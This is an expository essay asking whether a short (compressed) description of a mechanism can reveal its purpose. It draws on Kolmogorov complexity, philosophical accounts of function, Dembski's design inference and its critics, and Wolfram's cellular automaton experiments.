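# Can Compressibility Show That a Mechanism Has a Purpose?

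## What compression and purpose mean

A person can work out how the parts of an unknown device move and still not know what, if anything, the device is for. One proposed way to find out, borrowed from data compression, is to look for a short description of the device, since anything that serves a purpose should have one. The objection is that compressing a mechanism means deciding which of its parts matter, and that anyone who can decide this has already assumed a purpose. In this dispute, a mechanism is any physical system or program that someone describes by its parts and the rules they follow, so hearts and clocks both count. "Compress" and "purpose" each have several meanings, and the outcome of the argument depends on which ones the speaker intends.

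The Roman dodecahedron is a real example of an unknown device. A volunteer group, the Norton Disney History and Archaeology Group, found one of these hollow, twelve-sided metal objects in a farmer's field in Lincolnshire, England. Scientific American's *Why Did Ancient Romans Make this Baffling Metal Dodecahedron?* gives its height as 8 centimetres and its weight as 254 grams. About a hundred have turned up, all in northwestern Europe. According to Archaeology Magazine's *Roman-Era Dodecahedron Discovered in England* (2024), they bear no inscriptions, no Roman text describes them, and guesses about their use include toys, dice, maces and range-finders for artillery. Popular Science's *Ancient, mysterious 12-sided object still baffles archeologists* reports how the finders have tried to narrow the possibilities. The objects have no standard size, so the group doubts that anyone took measurements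 with them, and they lack the kind of wear seen on blades, so the group rules out tools. In each argument, the group starts with a supposed purpose, one proposed as a hypothesis, and considers what the object would look like if the hypothesis were true. The group assumes that the makers had some purpose, whereas the compression test would have to show whether there is a purpose at all.

### Three senses of purpose

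The dodecahedron's finders are asking about its designed purpose, which is what its maker intended it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* defines an artifact as an object that someone has intentionally made for a certain purpose. If the Romans made dodecahedra as dice, the objects are dice even if nobody ever rolled one.

Biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood, although on the usual scientific view nobody designed it. They can mean this as a claim about selected purpose, which is what natural selection favoured the thing for. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) traces the idea to the philosopher Larry Wright. On his analysis, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Later philosophers interpreted "because" in Darwinian terms,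 so that hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners to survive and reproduce. This history distinguishes a function from an accidental benefit. Noses hold up glasses, for example, but no nose is there because it does so. The history also explains how a heart that has stopped pumping can be malfunctioning, since it still belongs to a line of hearts that selection favoured for pumping.

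This account is hard to apply when a trait has spread for different reasons over a long history. Feathers may have spread first because of mating displays, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they made good flight surfaces. Which of these is their function depends on which period counts, and critics complain that the theory leaves this vague. Robert Cummins dropped history altogether and defined a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the whole system. His definition applies to pistons as well as hearts, but it also allows a part to have a function in producing disease, and it does not account for malfunction. Once someone has chosen a capacity to explain, the definition can be used to identify what a part contributes to it, but not what the whole system is for.

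There is also ascribed purpose, the goal that it is useful to describe a thing as having. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an early paper on feedback and control, separated it sharply from the designer's intention. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock's movement does not head for any particular final state. A roulette wheel's designer even intends it to behave without a goal. A target-seeking torpedo does behave purposefully in their sense, because signals from the target correct its course whenever it strays, which engineers call negative feedback. They called the torpedo's purposefulness intrinsic, but their definition is looser than that word suggests. It covers any behaviour that an observer may interpret as directed at a goal, and they admitted that the phrase was vague.

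In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) argued that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's attempts to explain and predict it. His example was a person trying to predict the moves of a chess computer. From the physical stance, the person applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, the person assumes that each component does its job and works through the program. By 1971, the best chess computers were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. The person can still take the intentional stance, crediting the machine with information and goals and asking what the most rational move would be. Dennett considered the choice among the stances pragmatic.

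In his remarks on the design stance, Dennett noted that the notion of a function is relative to a purpose, and that a diagram may or may not contain information about functions. This matters to anyone who plans to compress a mechanism, because a drawing that labels one lever "brake" contains information about purpose before any compression starts.

A thing can have a purpose in one of these senses but not in another. The clock has a designed purpose, although Rosenblueth and his colleagues held that it has no goal of its own. The heart has a selected purpose but no designer. Designed and selected purposes depend on how a thing came to exist, so two physically identical objects could have different purposes. An ascribed purpose depends instead on how the thing behaves and what the observer can predict by other means.

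### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of an object is the number of bits (zeros and ones) that it takes to specify the object in some stated language. Kolmogorov complexity is the description length one gets by choosing the best possible description. Fix a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can run any program whatever given enough time and memory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is then the length of the shortest program $p$ that makes $U$ print $x$ and stop:

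$$K_U(x) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A program can print a string of 1,000 zeros with one instruction to print 0 a thousand times. Encoding the number 1,000 takes about ten bits, and the instruction to repeat takes the same number of bits however long the string is.

A program can always print the record of 1,000 fair coin tosses by quoting it in full, which takes slightly more than 1,000 bits. A much shorter program would exist only by luck. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) show why with a counting argument in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. There are fewer than $2^{990}$ programs shorter than 990 bits, and each prints at most one string, but there are $2^{1000}$ possible records. So fewer than one record in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits, and fewer than one in a million has one that saves more than twenty. According to *A Short Introduction to Kolmogorov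 Complexity* (2010), strings whose complexity is close to their length pass every known test of randomness.

Many ordinary regularities fall between these extremes. Over a long run, the record of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten can be compressed to a little under half its length. The binary digits of π look like fair coin tosses, but a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants.

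The definition also applies to mechanisms, because any finite object can be written as a string, and to rules. *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) defines the complexity of a computable function as the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ simulate a machine computing that function. An investigator could therefore measure the complexity of a device's blueprint or of the rule the device carries out, and the two figures may differ.

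All of this depends on $U$, and a different computer might favour different strings. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal programming languages there is a constant $C$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C$$

To prove this, suppose the shortest Java program for $x$ is 5,000 bits long. Somebody who has only LISP can write a compiler that translates Java into LISP, then run the same 5,000 bits through it. The LISP complexity of $x$ is therefore at most 5,000 bits plus the length of the compiler, which does not depend on $x$. A compiler from LISP to Java gives the corresponding bound on the Java complexity of $x$.

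Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, points out that the invariance theorem holds only for universal machines that are "optimal", a condition that popular statements leave out. Optimal machines avoid the kind of waste found in a computer that runs a program only if the user types it twice in a row. That computer is still universal, but it doubles every complexity, so the increase has no constant upper limit.

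The constant does not depend on the object, but it need not be small. If the compiler took 100,000 bits, two languages could disagree completely about which of two 1,000-bit gadgets is simpler, though the difference would hardly matter for a billion-bit blueprint. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore treat the theory as one about how complexity grows as strings get longer, and say that a complexity figure for a single object does not mean much. Someone examining one device has only a single object, which leaves room to argue about whether the choice of language can be neutral.

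### Why nobody can compute the shortest description

Exhaustive search can't reliably find $K(x)$, because some programs run forever and no general procedure can tell which ones. This is the halting problem. The search would have to run every program up to roughly the length of $x$ and pick the shortest one that prints $x$ and stops, but a program that is still running after a year might print $x$ tomorrow, or never.

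A short proof shows that no program can compute the complexity of every string. Suppose such a program existed. We could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity is at least one million bits. The second program would contain the first, which has some fixed length, and the number one million, which takes about 30 bits in the coding that Grünwald and Vitányi use. Unless the first program is enormous, the second would be far shorter than a million bits. Yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the first program is enormous, we can replace the million with a much larger number, which adds only a few bits to the second program, and the same contradiction follows.

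People can approach the answer from above. Vitányi describes running all the candidate programs for a limited time, noting the shortest that has printed $x$ so far, and then repeating this with more time. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but nobody can tell in general when it has done so. No comparable procedure approaches the value from below.

Practical compressors such as gzip give upper bounds for the same reason. The compressed file and the decompressor together amount to a program that prints the original, so the shortest program cannot be longer than that pair. It can be much shorter. Gzip would save almost nothing on the first million binary digits of π, though a short program can print them. Vitányi has to assume that the data contain no constructs like π or universal Turing machines, only regularities that a good compressor finds, in order to treat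 the compressed length as close to the true complexity. This assumption is reasonable for a lot of natural data but riskier for an unknown device, which may well contain a computer. If a search finds no short description, it may simply have missed one.

### Lossless and lossy compression

Everything so far concerns lossless compression, which lets us recover the original exactly from a shorter description. Lossy compression keeps only some features of the original. Suppose a shopper photographs a till receipt. A lossless format stores the picture in fewer bits and preserves every pixel, including the grain of the paper. A lossy format such as JPEG can save much more space by smoothing away the grain while keeping the prices legible. The smoothed picture still has everything the shopper needs for a refund, but it may have lost the evidence an investigator needs to tell whether the receipt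 was forged. Somebody choosing between lossy versions therefore needs a distortion measure, which is a rule for rating how bad each difference from the original is.

### A shorter description and a smaller mechanism

People also say "compress" when they mean removing parts from a mechanism, which is different from shortening its description. For example, a control panel with 4,096 identical switches in a square grid can be described briefly by giving the plan of one switch and the instruction to repeat it in 64 rows of 64. This shortens the description without removing any switches.

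Removing one switch from an arbitrary place makes the mechanism smaller but its description about twelve bits longer, because the description must specify which switch is missing. If we instead toss a coin for each switch in the original panel and remove those that come up tails, we lose about half the parts, and the description grows by about 4,000 bits. We can therefore infer very little about the length of a description from the number of parts alone. Removing a part shortens the description when the part was irregular or when its absence leaves a simpler pattern.

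Another difference is that removing only redundant parts requires first choosing something to preserve, since a part is redundant when its removal leaves that thing unchanged. Rewriting the blueprint losslessly requires no such choice, because it preserves the whole blueprint. The charge that compression means deciding which parts matter therefore applies directly to stripping a mechanism down and to compressing it lossily. It needs a further argument to apply to only rewriting a complete blueprint losslessly in fewer bits, perhaps one about how the blueprint came to contain what it does.

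## The argument for the test and the charge of circularity

People who know what a device is for can predict some of what it does. Someone who learns that a box with a dial is a kitchen timer can expect it to ring after the set time, without opening the box. Wolfram (2002), in *A New Kind of Science*, makes this point more generally when discussing how people might recognise an artifact built by extraterrestrials. He argues that saying a system achieves a definite purpose summarises at least part of what the system does. If the purpose has a simple description, that part has a simple summary.

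Wolfram was not proposing to test for purpose by compressing things, but his observation is a natural starting point for an argument that such a test should work. A reconstruction of the whole argument needs several more steps:

1. If a mechanism has a purpose, then stating the purpose summarises at least part of what the mechanism does.
2. The purpose has a short statement.
3. So at least part of what the mechanism does has a short description.
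4. If part of what a mechanism does has a short description, then so does the whole mechanism.
5. So every mechanism with a purpose has a short description.
6. Every mechanism with a short description has a purpose.
7. So a mechanism has a purpose exactly when it has a short description.

Steps 1 to 3 follow Wolfram, provided the purpose is simple. He rejects step 4. Step 6 is the converse of step 5 and would need its own argument.

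### From a simple purpose to a simple mechanism

Step 2 is not always true, because some purposes take a long time to state. If a locksmith builds a lock to open for one code of 1,000 random digits, a complete statement of what the lock is for includes the code. A shorter statement, that the lock opens for the right code, doesn't let us predict which code will work.

Whether a purpose looks simple also depends on what the observer knows. Wolfram gives the example of a system that generates the digits of π. Someone who knows traditional mathematics can describe the output in a few words and might well conclude that the system's purpose is to generate π. Anyone else would see digits in no apparent order and would be unlikely to suspect a purpose. Kolmogorov complexity depends less on the observer, but the investigator may still fail to find the short program for π.

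Step 4 has a more serious problem, because it moves from a part to the whole. "Rings after the set time" is true of both clockwork and electronic timers, and nobody could rebuild either from those words. A statement of purpose is a lossy description, and what it leaves out can need a long description.

Step 4 seems plausible because so many familiar machines are simple. Wolfram attributes this to traditional engineering practice. Engineers build systems from elements whose behaviour they can predict, often with a simple formula, and the results tend to make simple repetitive motions. Wolfram argues that people need to foresee what their artifacts will do because otherwise they could not tell whether the artifacts would achieve their intended purposes. Nature presumably has no such need. If Wolfram is right, clocks and ploughs are simple because their makers needed to predict what they would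 do, and we should not expect the same simplicity in hearts, which natural selection shaped without foresight.

Wolfram's evidence comes from cellular automata, simple programs that repeatedly recolour a line of cells. In the basic kind, every cell is black or white. At each step, a fixed rule determines a cell's new colour from its own previous colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so each rule lists eight new colours, and there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. In *More Cellular Automata*, a section of the same book, Wolfram numbers them from 0 to 255 by reading the eight colours as the digits of a binary number. Under rule 254, for example, a cell becomes black if it or either neighbour was black on the previous step. Wolfram starts with one black cell and draws each step as a row below the last, which gives a solid black triangle.

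Some cellular automata with more colours can double the width of whatever pattern they start with. Wolfram shows one that an engineer might build, which uses six colours and works slowly, doing one thing at a time. Another uses four colours and is much faster because it works on many cells at once. Wolfram then searched all the roughly 8 trillion rules with fewer than four colours and found 4,277 three-colour rules that also double their input. Many of these work in ways that look more complicated than familiar artifacts, and some look more like natural systems. "Double the width" is a short statement of purpose, but no one could work out from it which of the 4,277 rules they are looking at or what happens between the start and the finish.

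These examples show that a simple purpose can go with complicated behaviour, but not that it can go with a long description, because a three-colour rule is a table of 27 answers and takes at most 43 bits. A better example is a device that stores a secret key of a million bits, which its maker chose by tossing a coin. The device has the simple purpose of keeping messages private, but its full description almost certainly takes about a million bits. The purpose explains why the description is so long, since a key with a short description would be easier to guess. Step 4 is therefore false, and so is the claim in step 5 that every mechanism with a purpose has a short description.

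That leaves step 3, which is only the claim that some part of what the mechanism does has a short description. This is true of almost everything. Even a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses can be partly described in a few words, as having 1,000 entries, about half of them heads. An investigator has to specify which part of the mechanism's behaviour must have a short description before step 3 can rule anything out.

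### Why a short description is not enough

Even if step 5 were true, it would make a short description only a necessary condition for having a purpose. An investigator who could prove that a mechanism had no short description could then conclude that it had no purpose. But finding a short description would not show that the mechanism had a purpose, because things without a purpose might have short descriptions too. It would show this only if a short description were a sufficient condition, as step 6 claims.

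Crystals show that compressibility is not enough to establish a purpose. A perfect cube of table salt one millimetre across contains more than $10^{19}$ ions. We can specify all their positions by describing one tiny block of the crystal and stating how many times it repeats in each direction. Each of these three counts takes about 21 bits. Few artifacts compress nearly as well, yet nobody designed natural salt crystals, and they did not evolve by natural selection.

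A defender of step 6 might reply that the crystal has an ascribed purpose. Wolfram notes that people sometimes talk as though physical systems had the purpose of minimising their energy. But if such talk is enough to give a system a purpose, a great many physical systems have one, and finding a purpose in an unknown device would not distinguish it from a grain of salt.

### Dembski's attempt to infer design

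Dembski, a mathematician and theologian, argues for intelligent design, the view that some features of the living world point to an intelligent cause. In *Specification* (2005), he tried to infer a designer from a short description by adding a second condition, improbability.

Dembski begins by observing that a run of 100 heads is exactly as probable as any other record of 100 fair coin tosses, 1 in $2^{100}$, but only the run of heads makes people suspicious. He explains the difference with the counting argument that shows that most strings are incompressible. If a fair coin produces a record of $N$ bits, the probability that some program of at most $\delta$ bits prints it is less than $2^{\delta+1-N}$. For 1,000 tosses and a program of at most 100 bits, the bound is $2^{-899}$.

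The pattern in one of his examples is harder to spot. The example is a 100-bit sequence that lists the binary strings in order (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on), so it begins 0100011011. It has about as many ones as zeros, and it contains a run of seven zeros, which is typical of real tosses but which people tend to avoid when they invent a random-looking sequence. Anyone who notices the pattern will stop believing that the sequence came from a fair coin.

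Dembski extends the idea from coin tosses to any event that matches a pattern $T$. He says that an observer $S$ may reject a chance hypothesis $H$ when

$$10^{120} \cdot \varphi_S(T) \cdot P(T \mid H) < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $P(T \mid H)$ is the probability, if $H$ is true, of an event that matches the pattern $T$, and $\varphi_S(T)$ is the number of patterns that $S$ can describe at least as simply as $T$. The number $10^{120}$ is the computer scientist Seth Lloyd's estimate of how many bit operations the observable universe could have performed so far. Dembski uses it as an upper limit on the number of opportunities for such an event. Dembski infers design once the observer has rejected every relevant chance hypothesis in this way.

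Dembski includes the factor $\varphi_S(T)$ because observers often notice a pattern only after seeing the event. He compares this to an archer whose arrow has hit a tiny target on a large wall. The hit is less impressive if the wall has many other tiny targets, so Dembski counts them all.

Dembski's main biological example is the bacterial flagellum, a rotating filament that some bacteria use to swim. He described it as a "bidirectional rotary motor-driven propeller" and treated this description as four concepts from a vocabulary of 100,000. This gives about $10^{20}$ patterns that are at least as simple. The inequality then holds only if the probability of the flagellum arising through evolution and other material processes is below $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-140}$. Dembski acknowledged that nobody had calculated this probability precisely, though he thought preliminary estimates supported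 him.

In *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's “complex specified information”*, Elsberry and Shallit (2009) accept that a record's compressibility can be a good reason to reject the idea that a fair coin produced it. They discuss Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic election official in New Jersey who was supposed to assign ballot positions fairly but put the Democrats first in 40 of 41 elections. If a 10-bit program could print such a record, the probability of a fair coin producing one that compressible would be at most about one in a billion. But many other processes could have produced the record, and not all of them involve a plan. For example, they suggest, less seriously, that a brain disease had left Caputo unable to write the word "Republican". They conclude that an investigator has to compare design with the other explanations. Someone who infers design whenever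 the known alternatives fail will tend to find it wherever an event's history is obscure.

Astronomers made this comparison in 1967, after Jocelyn Bell detected radio pulses arriving every 1.337 seconds. Her team considered an intelligent source and named the signal LGM-1, for "little green men". They gave up the idea when their measurements ruled out a source on Earth and similar signals turned up from other directions, since several civilisations seemed implausible. The pulses came from spinning neutron stars. Elsberry and Shallit argue that Dembski's method would have given the wrong answer here.

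Elsberry and Shallit also return to crystals. If a pane of glass were divided into tiny cells, each with an even chance of holding a water molecule, the symmetrical patterns of ice would be easy to describe and extremely improbable, and Dembski's method counts that combination as evidence of design. Dembski replies that the patterns are not improbable, because the properties of water make ice form them. This is a good reply for ordinary ice, but it depends on knowing the physics. Snow crystals occasionally form triangular plates, and nobody had a detailed explanation of these when Elsberry and Shallit wrote. They say Dembski's method would count the triangular plates as designed, but not ordinary six-sided snowflakes.

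This is a serious problem for using the method on an unknown device. To judge how improbable the device is, an investigator must know what processes could have produced it, and if the investigator knew that, the device would not really be unknown. Elsberry and Shallit suggest that short descriptions are better evidence of a simple computational process, which physics and chemistry may be able to carry out unaided. Wolfram says much the same about prime numbers, which many different systems can generate without any apparent intelligence.

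Another weakness of Dembski's description of the flagellum is that it is short partly because it uses words for things with functions, "motor" and "propeller," and so already includes what the flagellum does for the bacterium. A description of how the flagellum's protein molecules fit together would be much longer. Elsberry and Shallit accuse Dembski of finding an arrow in a wall, painting a target around it, and justifying the target.

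They found a small example in one of Dembski's earlier books, which prints a 1,000-bit signal that supposedly encodes the prime numbers from 2 to 89. Dembski holds that background knowledge must let an observer identify a pattern without consulting the event itself. But the printed signal leaves out 59, so the obvious description does not fit it, and an observer would have to check the signal to find that out.

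Even if the method worked, it would show only that a mechanism had a designer. Dembski cites the philosopher Elliott Sober's remark that archaeologists can recognise tools whose function they do not know. We know that the Roman dodecahedron was designed, for example, but not what it was for.

### The charge of circularity

Almost every mechanism has some part of its behavior that is easy to describe, so the search for a purpose needs a short description of a particular part. This leads to the charge that the test is circular. To compress a mechanism down to what matters, the investigator must already know what matters, which is presumably whatever serves the mechanism's purpose. The investigator must therefore know the purpose before starting.

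A clockwork kitchen timer ticks as it runs and rings a bell when the time is up. Someone who thinks it is for timing eggs will keep the bell in the description and treat the ticking as a side effect, while someone who thinks it is a metronome will do the reverse. Both can compress the timer to a few words, and neither compression shows who is right about its purpose.

Wolfram's own criterion for recognising purpose raises the same issue. He suggests asking whether a system does much that is extraneous to its supposed purpose. He illustrates this by comparing rule 254, which produces the solid black triangle, with rule 30.

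Under rule 30, if a cell and its right-hand neighbour were both white, the cell takes the previous colour of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour. Rules 30 and 254 differ in only three of the eight cases. Starting from one black cell, both produce a triangle that grows by one cell on each side at every step. But the inside of rule 30's triangle is highly irregular. Wolfram could see diagonal bands on the left and scattered white triangles, but far less order than one would expect from such a simple rule.

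Suppose someone wanted to generate a uniformly expanding pattern. Wolfram thinks it much more plausible that they would have set up rule 254 than rule 30, because rule 30 also does a lot that appears irrelevant to this purpose.

Only the supposed purpose makes the irregular interior irrelevant. The same table of eight answers produces the edges and the interior, and nothing in the table marks the interior as a by-product. Description length doesn't distinguish the two rules either, since each table takes eight bits. After 1,000 steps, each triangle contains about a million cells, but a program that simulates cellular automata can print either one from about twenty bits of instructions. The solid triangle may have an even shorter program, but the difference is tiny compared with a million bits. Rule 30's triangle looks much more complicated, but both triangles have very low Kolmogorov complexity.

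Now suppose the purpose is to generate sequences that look random. Wolfram says that rule 30 is useful for this in practice. The sequence comes from the column of cells directly below the first black cell. Wolfram found that it did not repeat in the first million steps, and none of his tests showed any meaningful departure from randomness. The same column in rule 254 is all black, so rule 254 is useless for this.

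With this change of purpose, the irregularity that seemed irrelevant becomes essential, and much of the outline, which was what mattered under the original hypothesis, becomes irrelevant. A cell can affect only its immediate neighbours at the next step, so its influence travels at most one cell per step. If someone runs rule 30 for 1,000 steps, about half the cells in the triangle, including both edges for roughly the last 500 steps, are too far out to affect the central column before the run ends.

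| Supposed purpose | Rule 254 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a uniformly expanding pattern | Does so, with little extra | Expands uniformly, with a lot of extra detail |
| Generate a random-looking sequence | Fails | Does so, as far as Wolfram's tests can tell |

The random-looking sequence can also mislead anyone who runs the compression test on a device's output. An ordinary compressor would barely shorten the central column, so an investigator who had only that column would count the result as evidence against a purpose, even though the same result would be evidence that a random-number generator works.

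### Three meanings of "circular"

Someone who calls the test circular might mean that its definitions are circular. They would be if we defined a mechanism's purpose as whatever its relevant parts achieve, and its relevant parts as the ones that serve its purpose, and we could not use those definitions to identify either. Wolfram's criterion does not have this fault. He says that people tend to describe a system in terms of purpose when this seems simpler than describing its mechanism. He judges what is extraneous by reference to a supposed purpose, but he does not define purpose as whatever is left without the extraneous behaviour.

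A more damaging charge is that the procedure needs its own answer as an input. An investigator could decide that only the outline of rule 30's triangle matters, discard the interior, and then claim that the remaining simple shape proves that rule 30 is for making expanding patterns. This would be circular, because the investigator assumed the conclusion when choosing what to keep. The same investigator could have kept only the central column and "proved" that rule 30 is for generating random-looking sequences.

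The mildest charge of circularity is that the procedure has to start from a hypothesis, which it can then test. The finders of the Roman dodecahedron started this way when they considered whether it was a measuring device. They needed the hypothesis to know that size was worth checking, but they did not need it to be true.

The comparison of rules 254 and 30 supports only this mildest charge against Wolfram's criterion. A test is circular if only someone who already knows the answer can run it. This test is not circular, because an investigator can try both supposed purposes on both rules without knowing which is correct. The results differ, and rule 254 fails completely as a source of random-looking sequences. The charge of assuming the answer at the start applies to investigators who treat their choice of what to keep as something they discovered by compressing.

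One remaining problem with needing a hypothesis is that some hypotheses are too easy to satisfy. If the purpose of rule 30 is to produce exactly the pattern that rule 30 produces, nothing it does is extraneous. Requiring the purpose to be short does not rule this out, because "run rule 30" is very short. The better objection is that this hypothesis merely repeats the mechanism, so describing rule 30 in terms of purpose is no simpler than describing its mechanism.

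Another problem is that a mechanism can suit a purpose that nobody gave it. Wolfram found rule 30 while studying what the simplest rules do, and its usefulness as a source of random-looking sequences became clear only afterwards. He considers a stricter criterion, which requires the system to be the minimal one that achieves the purpose. This would exclude much real engineering, including the slow six-colour automaton for doubling a pattern, because engineers rarely get close to the minimum. Meeting the criterion would not prove design either. Wolfram points out that any procedure for finding minimal rules, such as the exhaustive search he used, could also occur in nature without purpose or intelligence. He holds that nobody can ever tell for certain, just by looking at a system, that someone created it for a particular purpose.

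The result also depends on which purposes the investigator thinks of. Wolfram did not at first see most of his cellular automata as achieving any purpose, and changed his mind only as he developed the ideas in the book. An investigator who had considered only the purpose of producing an expanding pattern would have found rule 30 wasteful and might not have considered other purposes.

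## Choosing what to compress

Lossless compression leaves nothing out, so an investigator can use it without guessing at a mechanism's purpose. But the investigator still has to choose whether to compress the rules the parts follow, everything the parts do, or the final result. The description lengths of these three can differ greatly for the same mechanism.

### Rules, behaviour and effect

Wolfram's essay *What's Special about Life?* (November 2025) uses a mechanism small enough for us to measure all three. The essay is about how having a purpose affects the details of a system's operation. Its first example is a cellular automaton with four colours. As in the two-colour automata, a cell's new colour depends on its own previous colour and those of its two neighbours. The automaton starts from a single coloured cell on a blank background and runs for 50 steps. Wolfram wanted the last row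 to be three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow.

Three cells in four colours can form $4^3 = 64$ combinations. The rule table gives a new colour for each, and a choice among four colours takes two bits, so the table takes at most 128 bits. The pattern can widen by one cell on each side at every step, so it is at most 101 cells wide by the end. A picture of the pattern with 51 rows and 101 columns takes 10,302 bits before compression, of which the last row takes 202.

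| Object | Contents | Bits before compression |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 64 new colours | 128 |
| Behaviour | 51 rows of 101 cells | 10,302 |
| Effect | Last row of 101 cells | 202 |

A description of the goal can be shorter than any of these, depending on the language. In a language made for describing rows of blocks, we could specify the finished row in 20 bits, using two for each of the three colours and seven for each of the two boundaries. But the phrase "three equal blocks of colour" takes 224 bits at eight bits a character, which is more than the row it describes. It also leaves out the order of the colours and how to divide the row, since 101 is not a multiple of three.

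Researchers who apply compression to cellular automata also have to choose what to compress. According to *Compression-based investigation of the dynamical properties of cellular automata and other systems* (2009), some earlier work classified automata by the complexity of their rule tables. The paper instead measures the complexity of the automata's output.

The two choices can give quite different pictures of a mechanism. Under the two-colour rule 22, a cell becomes black when exactly one of the three cells that affect it was black. The rule's table takes eight bits. Zenil (2013), in *Asymptotic Behaviour and Ratios of Complexity in Cellular Automata*, ran this rule from 50 starting patterns, each slightly different from the one before, and compressed the results. Of these runs, 28 were simple and periodic. Others looked random, and their compressed length kept growing as the runs went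 on. Starting with black, white, white, black gives one kind of behaviour, and changing the third cell to black gives the other. Someone who compresses a device's behaviour therefore has to choose which run to record, and might call the same device simple after one run and random after another.

### Why ideal compression barely separates the patterns

Every pattern that a four-colour automaton makes in 50 steps has a short program, as the triangles of rules 254 and 30 do. The rule table takes at most 128 bits and the number 50 takes six, so the total is about 134 bits plus a constant for the simulator and the starting cell. This holds for a rule picked at random as well as for one that Wolfram evolved to make three blocks.

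The computer scientist Aaronson makes the same point about any deterministic system in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*. To specify the system's state after $t$ steps, we need only its initial state and $t$, and writing down $t$ takes about $\log_2 t$ bits. The system may look increasingly messy, but its Kolmogorov complexity can increase only logarithmically with time.

In a language with a built-in simulator, the complexities of an evolved pattern and a random one can differ by at most about 134 bits, or 1.3 per cent of the uncompressed picture. Regular patterns may have somewhat shorter programs, because they may well use fewer of the 64 combinations, and a pattern that uses only 20 needs only 20 entries of the table. But the programs in both groups would be very short, and an investigator who had the shortest program for every pattern would struggle to tell from their lengths which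 rules had been evolved for a goal.

As one remedy, Aaronson suggests counting only programs that run quickly. This makes sense for a single late row, because a program that simulates the automaton has to work through all the earlier rows first. It helps much less with the whole pattern, because the simulation looks up just one table entry per cell, and any program that prints 5,151 cells must spend some time on each. A limit on running time would have to be very strict to exclude the simulation without excluding everything else.

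Aaronson also mentions a cruder substitute, the size of a gzip file. Gzip looks for repeated strings and gives shorter codes to common symbols. It doesn't try out cellular automaton rules, so it misses the 134-bit program, and its output is much longer for an irregular pattern than for a regular one. Gzip can separate the two groups only because it is far from an ideal compressor. A better compressor that recognised cellular automata would be a worse test for purpose, because it would compress both kinds of pattern to nearly the same size.

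Gzip would also be of little use on the other two objects in this example, the rule table and the last row. It adds at least 18 bytes (144 bits) to every file, which is more than the size of the entire rule table and more than half the size of the last row. For a mechanism this small, a practical compressor is useful only if the investigator applies it to the behaviour.

### Evolving a rule for a goal

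Wolfram finds his rules with a simplified version of natural selection. He starts from a null rule, which gives a trivially simple pattern. His program changes one randomly chosen entry in the rule table, runs the new rule, and compares the last row with the goal. It keeps the change unless the row is now further from the goal, then repeats the process. In one run, the automaton produced the three blocks exactly after about 4,000 of these steps. Most of the runs he stopped at 10,000 steps had not matched the goal exactly, though some came close.

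On Wright's analysis of function, the surviving rule has a selected purpose because it is there as a result of the row it produces. We also know what that purpose is without inferring it from the pattern, so we can use the experiment to check the compression test. We could not do this with something like the Roman dodecahedron, whose purpose is unknown.

The patterns became irregular early in the process, then mostly regular again as the errors disappeared. Wolfram calls the result mechanoidal behaviour, meaning patterns in which someone can pick out small mechanisms, such as repeated motifs or parts that work fairly independently, among patches of irregularity. His explanation is that most rules tend towards complicated behaviour, and a rule can produce a simple outcome only if something controls the complications.

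Wolfram tried a range of target rows and found that evolution generally needed fewer mutations and left fewer errors when the row was simpler. He judged simplicity by how well standard methods compress a row. One such method, run-length encoding, replaces each block of identical cells with its colour and length. He then set a harder task by picking a rule at random and using its output as the target, which guaranteed that at least one rule could succeed. Evolution readily found a rule with the same output when that output was simple, but many errors remained after 10,000 steps when it was complicated.

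The successful runs show how a rule behaves when it has evolved to achieve a simple goal, but the method seldom achieves complicated ones. This limits what we can learn from the runs, because a mechanism built for a complicated purpose, like the lock with its 1,000-digit code, might look quite different.

Some goals are out of reach for any rule of this kind. There are about $10^{38}$ four-colour rules but about $10^{61}$ possible last rows, so no rule can produce nearly all of those rows. Even a row with a short description may be unreachable. Wolfram examined the 128 two-colour rules that leave a blank background blank, and found that after three steps they can produce only 18 of the 128 possible rows of seven cells. Some repetitive rows that most people would call simple never appear. Whether a task is simple for a mechanism therefore depends partly on what the mechanism is made of.

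### Goals that leave most of the pattern free

The three-block goal concerns the last row, but Wolfram also tried goals for the column directly below the starting cell, such as a block of red followed by an equal block of blue. The solutions varied a lot. Close to the column they had recognisable mechanisms, but further away many had complicated behaviour that never interfered with the result. Anyone who compressed the whole picture of one of these would find a lot of irregularity, even though the rule met its goal perfectly.

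The same thing happened with goals for the shape of the pattern. When Wolfram asked for a triangle that widened by one cell every few steps, the edges were simple but the interiors were mostly complicated, much as in rule 30's triangle. When he asked for patterns that survived for exactly 50 steps, then died out, most solutions had no obvious mechanism anywhere. He suspects this goal is too loose to rule out irregular behaviour.

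Tighter goals had more effect. In one series, Wolfram required a larger and larger share of red cells across the whole pattern. As the required share rose, evolution took more mutations to reach it and the patterns became more regular.

He also asked for all four colours to occur equally often in the last row, in any arrangement. Evolution found solutions rather quickly, but some met the goal by luck, with equal numbers at step 50 and unequal numbers just before and after. Even the more orderly solutions were fragile, because changing the colour of one cell usually started a growing disturbance that made the numbers unequal.

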